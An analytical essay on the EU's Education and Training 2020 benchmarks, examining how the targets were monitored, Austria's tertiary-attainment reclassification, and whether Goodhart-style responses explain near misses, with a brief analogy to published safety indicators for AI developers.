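# The EU's 2020 education targets and published AI safety indicators: how those who are measured respond

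## The seven education targets and how they were monitored

Education and Training 2020, or ET 2020, was the framework through which European Union governments cooperated on education policy from 2009 to 2020. Its best-known part was a set of seven numeric targets, the "European benchmarks". Each benchmark set a level that the EU average should reach by 2020 on one indicator, a defined quantity that statisticians measure repeatedly, such as the share of 18 to 24-year-olds who left education early. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the figures for the EU and every member state each year, in later years in a report called the Education and Training Monitor. When the last Monitor of the decade came out in November 2020, the EU had clearly reached one of the seven targets.

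### From five targets for 2010 to seven for 2020

Education ministers had already set targets in May 2003, when they adopted five benchmarks for 2010 as part of the Lisbon strategy, the EU's plan to become the world's most competitive knowledge economy. They wanted to cut by a fifth the share of 15-year-olds who read poorly, reduce early school leaving to 10%, have 85% of 22-year-olds finish upper secondary school, raise the number of graduates in mathematics, science and technology by 15%, and have 12.5% of adults take part in learning.

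The Commission acknowledged that the EU had met only one of the five targets, in a set of questions and answers published as EUbusiness' *Progress and performance in education and training in EU countries* (2011). That target was for mathematics, science and technology, where the number of graduates had risen by 37% since 2000. The rise was more than double the target, which suggests that ministers had set it low, though the figures alone cannot prove that. Asked whether the other four had been too ambitious, the Commission replied that benchmarks also serve to find the best performers, so that other countries can learn from them, and that half of all member states were among the best in at least one area. This is a fair defence, since comparing countries can be useful even if the average never gets near the target, but it changes the purpose of the benchmarks.

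Ministers set new targets before the 2010 deadline for the old ones. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions of 12 May 2009 on a strategic framework* (2009) contains five benchmarks for 2020, three of them on subjects the old targets had covered. The target for early leaving stayed at 10%, with the deadline extended by a decade. The target for adult learning rose from 12.5% to 15%, although participation had been falling since 2005. For basic skills, ministers replaced the relative cut in poor reading with a fixed ceiling of 15%, and extended it to mathematics and science. They dropped the target for upper secondary completion and the one for science graduates, which was the only target the EU was meeting. They added targets for pre-school attendance and university-level attainment.

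In the same conclusions, ministers asked the Commission to propose further benchmarks on study abroad, employability and languages. They adopted the study abroad benchmark, which EU documents call learning mobility, at their meeting of 28 and 29 November 2011 (ACA, 2011). The European Commission's *Progress report on a Learning Mobility Benchmark* (2017) restates its two targets: 20% of higher education graduates, and 6% of 18 to 34-year-olds with an initial vocational qualification, should have studied or trained abroad. Ministers adopted the graduate employment benchmark on 11 May 2012, according to EUNEC's *Council conclusions on a benchmark on employability* (2012).

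The language benchmark was never added to the set. One obstacle remained in 2020, when the European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2020* (2020) noted that no common test of foreign language skills existed at European or international level.

That obstacle mattered because ministers had ruled in 2009 that benchmarks should rest solely on comparable data. In practice the rule favoured data that statisticians already collected. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the employability of graduates from education and training* (2012) noted in favour of the graduate employment benchmark that the data were already available and would involve no extra cost for governments or Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The benchmark on study abroad was the exception. When it was adopted, Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, reported that it would make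 the measurement of mobility more reliable and comparable, but nine years later the Commission still could not calculate it in full.

### What the figures showed in 2020

The table gives the last values in the 2020 Monitor for the EU with the United Kingdom (EU-28) and without it (EU-27), since the United Kingdom left in January 2020. Four of the seven benchmarks use the Labour Force Survey, the EU's household survey. Two use UOE, a set of administrative records that UNESCO, the OECD and Eurostat jointly collect from national authorities. One uses PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. ISCED is the international classification of qualifications by level of education. Its levels 5 to 8 count as tertiary, which roughly means university-level.

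| EU benchmark and definition | Data source | Starting value (EU-27 unless noted) | Last value, EU-27 | Last value, EU-28 | Target for 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early leaving: 18 to 24-year-olds with at most lower secondary education and no longer in education or training | Labour Force Survey | 14.0% (2009) | 10.2% (2019) | 10.3% (2019) | below 10% | Missed |
| Tertiary attainment: 30 to 34-year-olds with a qualification at ISCED levels 5 to 8 | Labour Force Survey | 31.1% (2009) | 40.3% (2019) | 41.6% (2019) | at least 40% | Met |
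| Pre-school: children from age 4 to the start of compulsory primary school who attend early childhood education | UOE | 90.3% (2009) | 94.8% (2018) | 95.3% (2018) | at least 95% | Missed for EU-27, met for EU-28 |
| Basic skills, reading: 15-year-olds below PISA level 2 | PISA | 19.2% (2009, basis not stated) | 22.5% (2018) | 21.7% (2018) | below 15% | Missed |
| Basic skills, mathematics: as above | PISA | 22.2% (2015) | 22.9% (2018) | 22.4% (2018) | below 15% | Missed |
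| Basic skills, science: as above | PISA | 21.1% (2015) | 22.3% (2018) | 21.6% (2018) | below 15% | Missed |
| Graduate employment: 20 to 34-year-olds in work who finished upper secondary or higher education one to three years earlier and are not studying | Labour Force Survey | 78.0% (2009) | 80.9% (2019) | 81.5% (2019) | at least 82% | Missed |
| Adult learning: 25 to 64-year-olds who took part in education or training in the previous four weeks | Labour Force Survey | 7.9% (2009) | 10.8% (2019) | 11.3% (2019) | at least 15% | Missed |
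| Study abroad, higher education: graduates with at least three months or 15 credits abroad | UOE, with OECD data for other continents | none given | 13.5% (2018), an underestimate | none given | at least 20% | Not fully calculable |
| Study abroad, vocational: 18 to 34-year-olds with an initial vocational qualification and a training period abroad | none in the Monitor | none given | none given | none given | at least 6% | No figure |

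Most starting values come from summary charts that the European Commission issued alongside its *Education and Training Monitor 2020* (2020). The charts don't label the group of countries, but their latest values match the Monitor's EU-27 column, so the earlier ones are very probably EU-27 as well. For basic skills, the charts go back only to 2015. The Commission writes in the Monitor that since 2009 the share of low achievers had grown in reading and science and stayed level in mathematics. All its reading averages exclude Spain, whose 2018 results were missing.

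Readers comparing Commission documents need to check which countries each figure covers, because the Commission used both EU-27 and EU-28 figures. Its leaflet on the results, *Education and training in the EU* (2020), gives EU-28 shares of low achievers (21.7, 22.4 and 21.6%) next to an EU-27 figure for tertiary attainment. A single chapter of the Monitor contains both sets of PISA shares. The Monitor sets the 2015 mathematics share of 22.2% beside the EU-28 figure, while the charts set it beside the EU-27 figure, so the share of low achievers appears to have grown by 0.2 points in the Monitor and by 0.7 points in the charts. The leaflet and the Monitor's executive summary also mistakenly name Estonia, Denmark, Poland and Finland as the four countries that met the reading target, giving percentages that are for mathematics. According to the Monitor's own chapter, Ireland should replace Denmark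 on the list for reading.

EU figures in older documents also cover a different set of countries. In 2011 the EU had 27 members, as it does now, but they included the United Kingdom and not Croatia, which joined in 2013. The 76.5% graduate employment rate that ministers gave for 2010 is for that earlier group.

The Commission concluded that Brexit had "not substantially affected" the evaluation of the EU's performance. The figures did change little, with the largest shift, in tertiary attainment, at 1.3 points. But even a small shift can change whether a target is met. The EU officially reached the pre-school benchmark in 2016, but removing the UK, which had full attendance, put the EU figure back below it.

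### The yearly cycle

Each Monitor used data that others had gathered. National statistical offices ran the Labour Force Survey, national authorities sent in their counts of pupils and graduates, and the OECD held its PISA test every three years. For the 2020 edition, the Commission took its figures from the databases in May and June, finished the manuscript on 15 September and published in November. The survey figures were for 2019, and the enrolment, mobility and PISA figures were for 2018. The final Monitor of the ET 2020 decade therefore contains no 2020 figure for any benchmark.

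The Commission's education department wrote the text, with contributions from Eurostat, the Commission's research centre and Eurydice, a network that describes national education systems. During drafting it consulted the Standing Group on Indicators and Benchmarks, a group of national experts. The group's role went beyond checking drafts. In 2012, for example, ministers wanted it to help choose the most suitable indicators for graduate employability. The governments whose results the Monitor compared therefore had their own representatives in the expert discussions about how to measure those results. There are good reasons to include national officials, who know where the data are weak, but including them also gave governments a chance to influence the definitions.

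The Monitor came out in two volumes. One compared countries on each benchmark and covered a theme for the year, which in 2020 was digital education. The other had a report on each member state, with recent reforms alongside the numbers. The Slovak report, for example, included the country's new system for accrediting universities.

From there the findings went into the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic and social policy. Governments submit reform programmes, the Commission assesses them, and the Council, where national ministers meet, sends each country recommendations. The first Semester, in 2011, produced sixteen recommendations relevant to education, according to the European Commission's *Education and Training for a smart, sustainable and inclusive Europe* (2011). In five of them, the Council told Austria, Denmark, Spain, Malta and the United Kingdom to act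 on early leaving. Another five dealt with tertiary attainment in Bulgaria, Czechia, Malta, Poland and Slovakia. These recommendations were more pointed than a place in a bar chart because they addressed each government by name and had the backing of its fellow governments.

The Council and the Commission also drew up joint reports on a slower cycle, one at the end of each working period, the first of which lasted three years. These were based on what governments had reported about themselves, and the 2009 conclusions allowed them to analyse individual countries only "with their full agreement". The Monitor was the Commission's own publication and routinely printed every country's figures, which made it much harder for a government to avoid being named there than in the joint reports.

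### Shared goals without obligations

None of this bound any country. The EU has no power to regulate education, as the Austrian Ministry of Education's *Education and Training 2020* explains, and member states design their own school systems. They cooperated through the open method of coordination, in which governments agree on shared goals and indicators, compare results and learn from one another, without binding law or penalties. Much of the daily work took place in working groups of national experts, who met for six months to two years on a single theme, and during visits in which one country showed its practice to others. In the papers for the Council of the European Union's *2012 Joint Report of the Council and the Commission* (2012), officials made clear that each member state could treat even the list of priorities as a "menu" and select from it.

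Ministers wrote in 2009 that nobody should consider the benchmarks "concrete targets for individual countries". Governments were to decide "how and to what extent" they could contribute, given their national priorities and economic circumstances. The 2012 text on graduate employment repeats this almost word for word.

Because the target was set for the EU average, large countries had the most influence on the result, and a small country could greatly improve its schools without changing the average by a tenth of a point. In 2019, nineteen of the 27 member states had early leaving rates below 10%, but the EU still missed the target. No individual government was obliged to meet it, and a minister in a country with poor results could always point out that the target applied to the EU as a whole.

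Two of the seven benchmarks, early leaving and tertiary attainment, carried more weight than the rest because they were also headline targets of Europe 2020, the EU's strategy for growth and jobs in that decade. Most governments also set national targets for these two, which journalists, opposition parties and the Commission could hold them to. The definitions varied between countries. Germany's target for tertiary attainment counted some qualifications below tertiary level, and France's covered people aged 17 to 33 instead of 30 to 34. If stronger pressure produces stronger responses, good or bad, those responses should be clearest in these two benchmarks.

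### Goodhart's law and five kinds of response

A measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it is used as a target. This is the general form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them for control.

An indicator stands in for something that is harder to observe, and the two tend to move together as long as nobody has a stake in the number. Once a reward or an embarrassment depends on the number, those being measured look for ways to move it, and the easiest way may not change what the indicator stands for. For example, the early leaving indicator is meant to capture young people who drop out without a useful qualification, but a 19-year-old with no upper secondary certificate is not counted as an early leaver while taking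 a short course outside the formal system. A government could in principle lower its rate by enrolling young people in such courses without bringing them any closer to a certificate, though this does not show that any government did so. The Commission warned in the 2020 Monitor that counting these courses may distort the picture.

How far the law applies depends on the consequences attached to an indicator. Where pay, funding or jobs depend on it, one would expect a good deal of distortion. The EU benchmarks brought publicity and, at most, a recommendation. They are therefore a mild test of the law, because governments had little to gain from manipulating the figures. Governments perhaps had equally little reason to do the expensive work of improving schools.

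For each benchmark, then, there are five responses to look for.

- Real change, where the thing behind the indicator improves. Other measures that carry no target should improve with it. If early leaving falls because more young people finish school, the share with an upper secondary certificate ought to rise.
- A change of definition, where someone redraws what counts. The sign of it is a break in series, a point after which figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Many such breaks are innocent. EU education statistics moved to a new version of ISCED in 2014 because the international classification had changed.
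- Selective disclosure, where those measured publish what flatters them and hold back or delay the rest. Common EU rules for surveys leave governments limited room for this. They have more when they report on themselves.
- Effort that stops at the threshold, where progress slows once a country has passed the line, or where policy concentrates on the cases closest to it.
- No response, where the indicator stays put or simply continues on the path it was already on. A rising trend that would have continued anyway is easily mistaken for success.

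Telling these apart is hard in the European case because every member state received the same benchmarks at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers can still compare trends before and after 2009, countries above and below a threshold, and indicators with and without a target, but the deep recession that began in 2008 makes all three comparisons less reliable. Ministers acknowledged that graduate employment depends on factors "beyond the scope of education and training policy". The Commission's 2020 leaflet calls the Monitor "instrumental in driving education reform", but the Monitor is the Commission's own publication.

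Companies that train general-purpose AI models ("developers") are also publicly measured. Outside groups grade their safety practices, test results for their models are published, and some of their reports are due on fixed dates or required by law. These are safety indicators, meaning published, repeatable measures of how safely a developer works or how safe a model is. A developer that scores badly could improve its practice, argue for a different definition, publish only the favourable results, do just enough to pass, or carry on as before. Would developers respond to safety indicators published on a schedule in the same ways European governments responded to the Monitor?

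## University-level attainment: the target that was met

Tertiary attainment among 30 to 34-year-olds rose in every member state between 2009 and 2019, and the EU-27 average reached 40.3%, just above the target. The European Commission reported national gains ranging from 1.4 percentage points in Finland to 22.5 in Slovakia, where the rate rose from 17.6% to 40.1%. Austria had the second-largest gain, from 23.4% to 42.4%. By the end of the decade, only Romania and Italy were still below 30%, and six countries were above 50%.

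The target applied to the average, so it could be met regardless of who the new graduates were. In 2019, women reached 45.6% and men 35.1%. The gap between urban and rural areas also grew. In 2009 the widest gap in any member state was 19 percentage points, but ten years later eight countries had gaps of more than 30.

### Austria's jump in 2014

Most of Austria's gain between 2010 and 2014 came in the last year. Cedefop's *On the way to 2020* (2015) gives an Austrian attainment rate of 23.5% in 2010 and 27.3% in 2013, far below the EU's 36.8%. The European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2015* (2015) gives 40.0% for 2014, a rise of 12.7 points in one year after a rise of 3.8 points over the previous three.

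The cause was a change in how statisticians classified one type of diploma. Many Austrian teenagers attend a higher vocational college, a five-year school that they usually enter at about 14. OECD's *Vocational education and training in Austria* lists these colleges as one of the country's three main vocational routes, along with apprenticeships and shorter vocational schools. Under the 1997 version of ISCED, their diploma was at level 4, which is post-secondary but not tertiary. The Labour Force Survey adopted the 2011 version in 2014, and Eurostat's *Implementation of ISCED 2011* (2017) explains that the same diploma then moved to level 5, the lowest tertiary level. As a result, several hundred thousand people who already had the diploma became tertiary graduates in the statistics.

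Austria recorded the second-largest gain of any country. Excluding the change from 2013 to 2014, it gained 6.3 points over the decade (3.9 from 2009 to 2013 and 2.4 from 2014 to 2019). That is 0.7 points a year, slightly below the EU average of 0.9.

Eurostat and the Commission handled the break in the Austrian data differently. Eurostat's *Europe 2020 education indicators in 2015* (2016) left out all Austrian figures from before 2014 because they were not comparable. The Commission's 2015 Monitor printed 23.6% for 2011 beside 40.0% for 2014 and did not mark a break in that row. The 2020 edition charted each country's rates for 2009 and 2019. The chart's notes explain the unusual national targets of Germany, France and Finland but do not mention the Austrian break, so a reader would naturally count Austria among the decade's great successes. Readers of AI scorecards can be misled in the same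 way when raters change their criteria between editions.

### What the new classification added to the EU average

The jump's effect on the EU average is roughly its size multiplied by Austria's share of the age group. Austria had about 8.9 million of the EU-27's 447 million inhabitants in 2019, or 2.0%, and probably a slightly higher share of 30 to 34-year-olds, perhaps 2.2%. Austria's rate would have risen somewhat in 2014 anyway. If it had kept rising by about 1.3 points a year, as it had before, the new classification accounts for 11.4 of the 12.7 points.

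- With a 2.0% share and a jump of 11.4 points, the addition to the EU average is 0.23 points.
- With a 2.2% share and a jump of 12.7 points, it is 0.28 points.

The EU beat its target by 0.3 points, so the Austrian change accounted for most of the margin. Without it, the average would have been 40.0% or 40.1%, still barely enough to meet the target. For the change to account for the whole margin, Austria would have needed about 2.4% of the EU's population in that age group.

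The estimate assumes that people with this diploma and no higher degree made up the same share of the age group in 2019 as in 2014. Such diplomas were still common in 2015, when graduates of short vocational courses at tertiary level made up 42.2% of Austria's first-time tertiary graduates, against 9.0% in the EU, according to Cedefop's *On the way to 2020* (2017).

In Germany, the rate for women fell from 33.7% in 2013 to 30.8% in 2014, the year of the new classification, after rising in each of the previous five years, according to Eurostat data republished in DBnomics' *Tertiary educational attainment by sex, age group 30-34* (2021). Women make up about half the age group and Germany has almost 19% of the EU-27's population, so even if the rate for German men stayed level, the fall took about 0.27 points off the EU average. That almost exactly cancels the Austrian gain. Eurostat treats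 the German series as continuous, and the fall may have some other cause, such as a change in how statisticians weighted the survey. But a real drop of 2.9 points in one year is hard to believe in so large a country, because hardly anyone loses a degree and only a fifth of the age group is replaced each year. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the EU met its target because of the change of classification.

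Brexit and the choice of year also explain much of the narrow margin. With the United Kingdom included, the EU rate for 2019 was 41.6%, and no plausible correction for Austria would lower that to 40%. Even without the UK, the rate had reached 41% by 2020, the actual deadline, according to Cedefop's *How many young people have tertiary level qualification*.

### Did Austria do it for the target?

Austria's education ministry knew early on that reclassifying courses could help the country meet the target. In May 2010, a year after ministers adopted the benchmark, *Internationale Einstufung der österreichischen Berufsbildung* (Schneeberger, 2010) examined how ISCED treated Austrian vocational qualifications. The ministry had commissioned the study from a research institute close to Austrian business. Schneeberger concluded that even with more university students, Austria could reach 40% only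 if it reviewed which courses it placed at level 4 and reclassified them where necessary.

Schneeberger also thought Austria's classification of its vocational courses undervalued its graduates when they applied for jobs abroad. Many countries counted nurses, police officers and bookkeepers as tertiary graduates if they had trained for two years after upper secondary school. Austria placed comparable courses at level 4, a category that other countries hardly used, because it traditionally treated the Matura, the school-leaving exam that gives access to university, as the border between secondary and tertiary education. Pupils at the higher vocational colleges take the Matura at the end of their fifth year, so Austrians regarded everything before it as secondary. Schneeberger wrote that experts had long known about the problem, but that the benchmark had made it impossible for policymakers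 to keep ignoring it.

He also proposed a solution in which the colleges would issue a certificate after three years and the last two years would then count as a tertiary course. He expected this to require a change in school law. The statistics now use much the same division. Since 2014 Austria has counted successful completion of the third year as an upper secondary qualification, and in the Eurostat series republished by DBnomics (2024), about 29% of Austrian 18-year-olds are in tertiary education. Most of them are probably pupils in the last two years of these colleges, since few Austrians of that age have started university.

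There are good reasons to doubt that ISCED was revised to help Austria meet its target, although Austria did benefit and the change looks suspicious. Austria had a national target of 38%, and Eurostat listed it among the twelve countries that had met theirs as soon as the 2014 figures came out. But UNESCO, the UN's education agency, revised ISCED for the whole world, of which Austria is a small part. Austria's statistics already marked these diplomas as equivalent to tertiary education under the old version. The Europe 2020 target also covered tertiary qualifications "(or equivalent)", in Cedefop's wording. The Austrian government had included equivalent qualifications in its national target from the start, so it could claim progress at home without the ISCED revision.

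An international classification still leaves room for judgement. Schneeberger pointed out that UNESCO sets the levels and criteria, but experts have to interpret them when they place a particular course. In discussing a separate European framework for qualifications, he also warned that people might place diplomas strategically, taking account of what competitors were doing.

The most likely explanation is that the benchmark made an old complaint more urgent and the revision of ISCED gave officials a chance to settle it. The study shows that the ministry had a motive, but it does not show that officials sought level 5 in order to reach the target, and the jump in the figures cannot show that either. As a response to a target, this was a change of definition, and quite a defensible one, but it meant that the rate no longer fairly measured how much Austrian education had expanded.

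### National targets with their own definitions

Several governments, including Germany's and France's, used their own definitions for their national targets, whereas the 2015 rates in this table use the common EU definition.

| Country | National target for 2020 | How the target differs from the EU definition | Rate in 2015, EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42% | Includes post-secondary qualifications at level 4 | 32.3% |
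| France | 50% | Covers ages 17 to 33 | 45.1% |
| Finland | 42% | Leaves out technological institutes | 45.5% |
| Austria | 38% | Includes qualifications equivalent to tertiary | 38.7% |

Germany's definition makes its target easier to meet because it adds people to the count, while Finland's is stricter than the EU's. Eurostat counted Finland among the countries that had met their targets in 2015, although the Finnish rate included the institutes and the target did not. Germany appeared to be almost ten points short, but part of that gap came from comparing a target that included level 4 with a rate that excluded it. A proper check would need a rate for each country, calculated by its own definition.

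National targets ranged from 26% in Italy to 66% in Luxembourg. Greece had chosen 32% and Latvia 34%. Both kept improving after they reached their targets, and by 2015 Greece was at 40.4% and Latvia at 41.3%. Some governments had clearly set targets they could hardly miss, so the number of countries that met their national targets is weak evidence of effort.

Even the common definition covers rather different things. Schneeberger complained that the German version of the benchmark misled Austrian readers by translating "tertiary" as *Hochschulabschluss*, a degree from a university or similar institution. Two countries can have equally good nurses but quite different tertiary rates if one trains them at university level and the other in vocational schools.

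### Did the target make a difference?

The Commission tried to answer this by comparing the ten years before 2009 with the ten years after. It divided the member states into those above and below 40% in 2009 and calculated how fast each group's rate had risen.

- In the countries above 40%, the increase slowed from 1.3 points a year to 0.5.
- In the countries below 40%, it was 0.3 points a year faster after 2009 than before.
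- In the EU as a whole, it slowed from 1.0 to 0.9 points a year.

The Commission's text puts 18 countries below the line and nine above, while the note to its chart lists 17 and ten. The Commission concluded that the target "may have played a role" in supporting national efforts. This pattern fits that conclusion, since one would expect it if the target had pushed countries that were behind and allowed those ahead to relax, but there are several other explanations.

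The most basic problem is timing. People aged 30 to 34 in 2019 were 20 to 24 in 2009, so most of those who went to university straight from school had enrolled before ministers adopted the target, or within a year or two of it. Governments could still persuade students not to drop out, or bring older people back to finish a degree, but they could do little to change how many of this generation started one. Slovakia's rate rose from 28.4% in 2015 to 40.1% in 2019, and the school-leavers behind that rise had mostly begun their studies between about 2003 and 2008. The Slovak reforms that the Commission describes date from 2018 and 2019. They dealt with limited teaching quality and courses that prepared students poorly for work, whereas the indicator counts diplomas and not what students learn.

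When ministers adopted the target, young people were already graduating at a rate high enough to meet it. Schneeberger noted that in the 19 EU countries covered by OECD statistics, tertiary graduates averaged 44% of people at the typical graduation age in 2007, although this figure may count some people twice because it adds long and short courses together. In 2010 he predicted that only a few countries would have difficulty reaching 40%. The target was also slightly below the existing trend. If the EU rate had kept rising by one percentage point a year from its 2009 level of 31.1%, it would have reached 41.1% in 2019, which is higher than the actual result.

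The way the Commission grouped countries is also a problem. A country could be above 40% in 2009 because it had always had many graduates or because its rate had risen quickly in the years before. Sorting countries by their level at the end of a period therefore selects some that have just had unusually fast growth, and we would expect these to slow down with or without a target. The averages are also weighted, and France and Spain have almost three-quarters of the population of the group above 40%. The slowdown therefore largely reflects those two countries, and Spain was in a severe economic crisis for much of the decade.

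The break in the Austrian series has less effect here. Austria has about 3% of the population of the countries below 40%, so the jump in its figures added roughly 0.04 points a year to their average, out of an acceleration of 0.3 points.

Individual countries do not follow the pattern very closely. The table uses the DBnomics series for women and covers the first eight member states by country code. The groups are the Commission's and are based on figures for women and men combined.

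| Country | Group in 2009 | Women's rate in 2009 | Points a year, 1999–2009 | Points a year, 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | above 40% | 47.7% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cyprus | above 40% | 49.3% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Denmark | above 40% | 46.3% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Austria | below 40% | 23.9% | 0.8 | 2.2 (0.9 without 2014) |
| Bulgaria | below 40% | 35.6% | 1.4 (from 2000) | 0.3 |
| Czechia | below 40% | 18.7% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
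| Estonia | below 40% | 43.2% | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Germany | below 40% | 29.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 (1.1 without 2014) |

Growth in attainment sped up sharply in Czechia and Estonia. It hardly sped up in Austria once the new classification is set aside, and it almost stopped in Bulgaria, although Bulgaria was well short of the target. In Germany it slowed slightly or sped up slightly, depending on how 2014 is treated. Eight countries are a small sample, and the Commission found the contrast between the two groups less clear for women than for men. Still, if the target had been driving the increase, Bulgaria's growth should have looked more like Czechia's. Catching up explains Czechia's growth fairly well, since Czechia started from under 20% and had the most room to grow, but it does not explain Bulgaria's slowdown either.

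The Commission also suggested saturation, meaning that growth fades as the share of young adults with a degree approaches half. There is plainly no fixed ceiling at that level. Among women in Cyprus, the rate rose from almost 50% in 2009 to 70.4% in 2020 without slowing down. In Belgium, the rate for women stayed close to 50% from 2009 to 2017, but then rose to 55.2% within two years. A weaker version of the idea may be true, because a country with many graduates has fewer people left to add. If so, growth in the leading countries could have slowed even if their governments had not relaxed their efforts.

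The trend after 2019 is perhaps the best evidence. If governments had been working towards 40%, one might expect progress to slow once the EU had passed it. *Tertiary Educational Attainment, Age Group 30-34* (Trading Economics, 2026), which republishes Eurostat data, gives an EU rate of 45.7% in 2025. That is a rise of 5.4 points in six years, or 0.9 points a year, the same pace as in the decade of the target. The comparison is imperfect because DBnomics marks another break in the Austrian series in 2021, and because the EU has since set a new target for a different age group, so some pressure remained.

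The EU rate thus rose by about one point a year before, during and after the target period. In *The Development of Tertiary Attainment*, which gives long-term projections for Austria and other countries, Barakat and Lutz treat continued expansion as normal and anything else as a break with the past. Growth might have slowed after 2009 without the target, since the recession squeezed public budgets. But the recession also made it harder for young people to find work, which gave them a reason to stay in education. The EU met its target, but the figures give little reason to think that the target caused the rise.

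## Early school leaving, pre-school attendance and graduate employment: three near misses

In the last Monitor of the decade, the EU-27 missed its targets for early leaving and pre-school attendance by 0.2 percentage points each, and its target for graduate employment by 1.1. These gaps were small enough that using a different year or a different set of countries closed all three. The reasons each figure changed therefore matter more than whether it met the target.

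### Who counts as an early leaver

The early leaving indicator does not count anyone who took a course in the four weeks before the survey interview, even a non-formal one that leads to no recognised qualification. The rate can therefore fall because more young people earn an upper secondary certificate, or because more of those without one took a course in those four weeks.

The completion rate is the share of 20 to 24-year-olds with at least an upper secondary qualification, so a 21-year-old without one lowers the rate even if they are attending a course. According to the European Commission, the rate rose by 4.8 points between 2009 and 2019, to 83.5%. Early leaving fell by 3.8 points over the same period. If governments had mostly been enrolling dropouts on short courses, early leaving would have fallen but completion would hardly have changed. The two measures cover different age groups,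 so the comparison is rough, but the improvement looks real for the EU as a whole.

A few countries do better than the EU average on one measure and worse on the other. In 2019 Luxembourg and the Netherlands had less early leaving than the EU average but also a lower completion rate, so a fairly large number of their young people had no certificate but were still in some kind of education. That may be harmless, since some people finish upper secondary school in their late twenties. Bulgaria and Hungary had above-average completion but also above-average early leaving. Young people there who don't get a certificate seem to get little education afterwards.

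The Commission wrote in 2020 that its strategy for the next decade would shift focus from early leaving to the completion rate. But the target that ministers adopted in 2021, below 9% by 2030, is again for early leaving, with the same four-week window. It is reasonable to keep a definition, even one with this weakness, to avoid breaking a long series.

### Three countries account for half the fall

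Spain and Portugal both had early leaving rates of 30.9% in 2009. By 2019 Spain's had fallen to 17.3%, still the highest in the EU, and Portugal's to 10.6%. Greece's fell from 14.2% to 4.1% over the same period. Spain has about 10% of the EU-27's population, and Portugal and Greece have a little over 2% each. Weighted by population, Spain's fall lowered the EU rate by about 1.4 points, Portugal's by 0.5 and Greece's by 0.2. Together they account for just over half of the total fall of 3.8 points.

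In Slovakia the rate rose instead, from 4.9% to 8.3%. The proportion of early leavers had grown by two-thirds, but it was still below 10%, so anyone who only checked which countries met the target would have missed the increase. A threshold for the average does not reveal this kind of deterioration in a single country.

The EU-27 rate of early school leaving fell below the 10% target in 2020, the deadline year, but too late for the last Monitor of the decade, which used figures for 2019. The European Commission's *Education and Training Monitor 2021* (2021) puts the 2020 rate at 9.9%. The pandemic disrupted schools and jobs that year, which makes it a poor year to judge by, but a fall of 0.3 points was not unusual.

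### Did the recession keep young people in school?

Spain, Portugal and Greece were also among the countries that suffered most in the economic crisis after 2008. Teenagers have less reason to leave school when there are few jobs to go to. In Spain, the building trade had employed many young men without qualifications before it collapsed. The recession could therefore have lowered early leaving even if education ministries had done nothing.

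The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Monitoring began in 2002, when the rate was 16.9%, according to the European Commission's *Early school leaving in the EU*. Euronews' *Where in the EU has the most early school dropouts* (2026) gives rates of 12.5% for men and 9.4% for women in 2015, or about 11.0% overall, and 9.1% overall in 2025.

| Period | Early leaving rate, start and end | Average fall, points a year |
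|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | 16.9% to 14.0% | 0.4 |
| 2009–2015 | 14.0% to about 11.0% | 0.5 |
| 2015–2019 | about 11.0% to 10.2% | 0.2 |
| 2019–2025 | 10.2% to 9.1% | 0.2 |

The early school leaving rate fell fastest during the economic crisis and more slowly once employers were hiring again. But the slowdown could also have happened because governments relaxed as they approached the 10% target, or because the last dropouts are the hardest to keep in school.

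The Commission's education department tested the effect of unemployment directly. It took data for the 28 countries from 2006 to 2017 and used a fixed-effects panel model, which compares each country with itself in other years, so that lasting differences between, say, Spain and Sweden drop out. The model related the early leaving rate to five conditions:

- the share of women aged 45 to 54 with at most lower secondary education, as a stand-in for the education of parents
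- the previous year's unemployment rate among 15 to 24-year-olds with little education
- spending per secondary school student, relative to GDP per head
- the share of 15 to 24-year-olds at risk of poverty or social exclusion
- the share of 15 to 24-year-olds born abroad, for which data began only in 2009

Two of these factors were statistically significant. A one-point rise in the share of women with little education was associated with a 0.4-point rise in early leaving. From 2009, a one-point rise in the share of young people born abroad was associated with a 0.3-point rise in early leaving. Youth unemployment, spending and poverty were not significant.

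That is weak evidence against the recession as the main cause. The early leaving rate covers people aged 18 to 24, and the Commission acknowledges that many of those counted as early leavers left school some time ago, when the job market was different. A 24-year-old may have dropped out at 17, but the model goes back only one year. A recession can also keep students in school by removing the jobs that tempt them to leave, or push them out by reducing the family income that lets them stay. If these effects roughly cancel out across the 28 countries, the model will show no effect, even if the loss of jobs kept many students in school in Spain.

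The result for parents' education also needs some caution. In most countries the share of middle-aged women with little schooling falls every year as better-educated generations reach that age, and early leaving was falling at the same time. Any two series that both fall over time will appear related, whatever the cause. The Commission mentions no adjustment in its model for changes common to all countries, so part of the 0.4 may reflect policy or the economy. It also lists no measure of education policy apart from spending, so the model cannot show whether the target made a difference. The Commission calls its findings "suggestive evidence" of the role of family background, which seems about right.

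If young Spaniards had stayed in school only because there was no work, more of them should have left once work returned after the crisis. Instead, Spain's early-leaving rate fell further, to 12.8% in 2025, and Greece's fell to 3.0%, according to The Brussels Times' *Early school leaver rates drop EU-wide, but disparities persist across nations* (2026). The recession probably brought forward some of the fall, but the longer decline began well before the 2020 target and has not reversed since.

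There is no clear sign that early school leaving fell faster after ministers renewed the target in 2009. If the rate had kept falling by 0.4 points a year, as it did from 2002 to 2009, it would have been 9.9% in 2019 and the EU would have met its target. If it had kept falling by the same proportion each year, about 2.7%, it would have been 10.7%. The actual rate was 10.2%, which is worse than the first projection but better than the second.

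### Pre-school attendance and the effect of Brexit

Pre-school attendance hardly changed in the years that decided the result.

| Children from age 4 to compulsory primary school | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-28 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| EU-27 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

In the first row, the EU passed its 95% target in 2016 and stayed above it, but in the second it never reached the target. ETUCE's *Education and Training Monitor Report 2020* (2020), a summary by the European federation of teachers' unions, simply reported that the EU had missed the target, which was correct for the EU as it was at the time.

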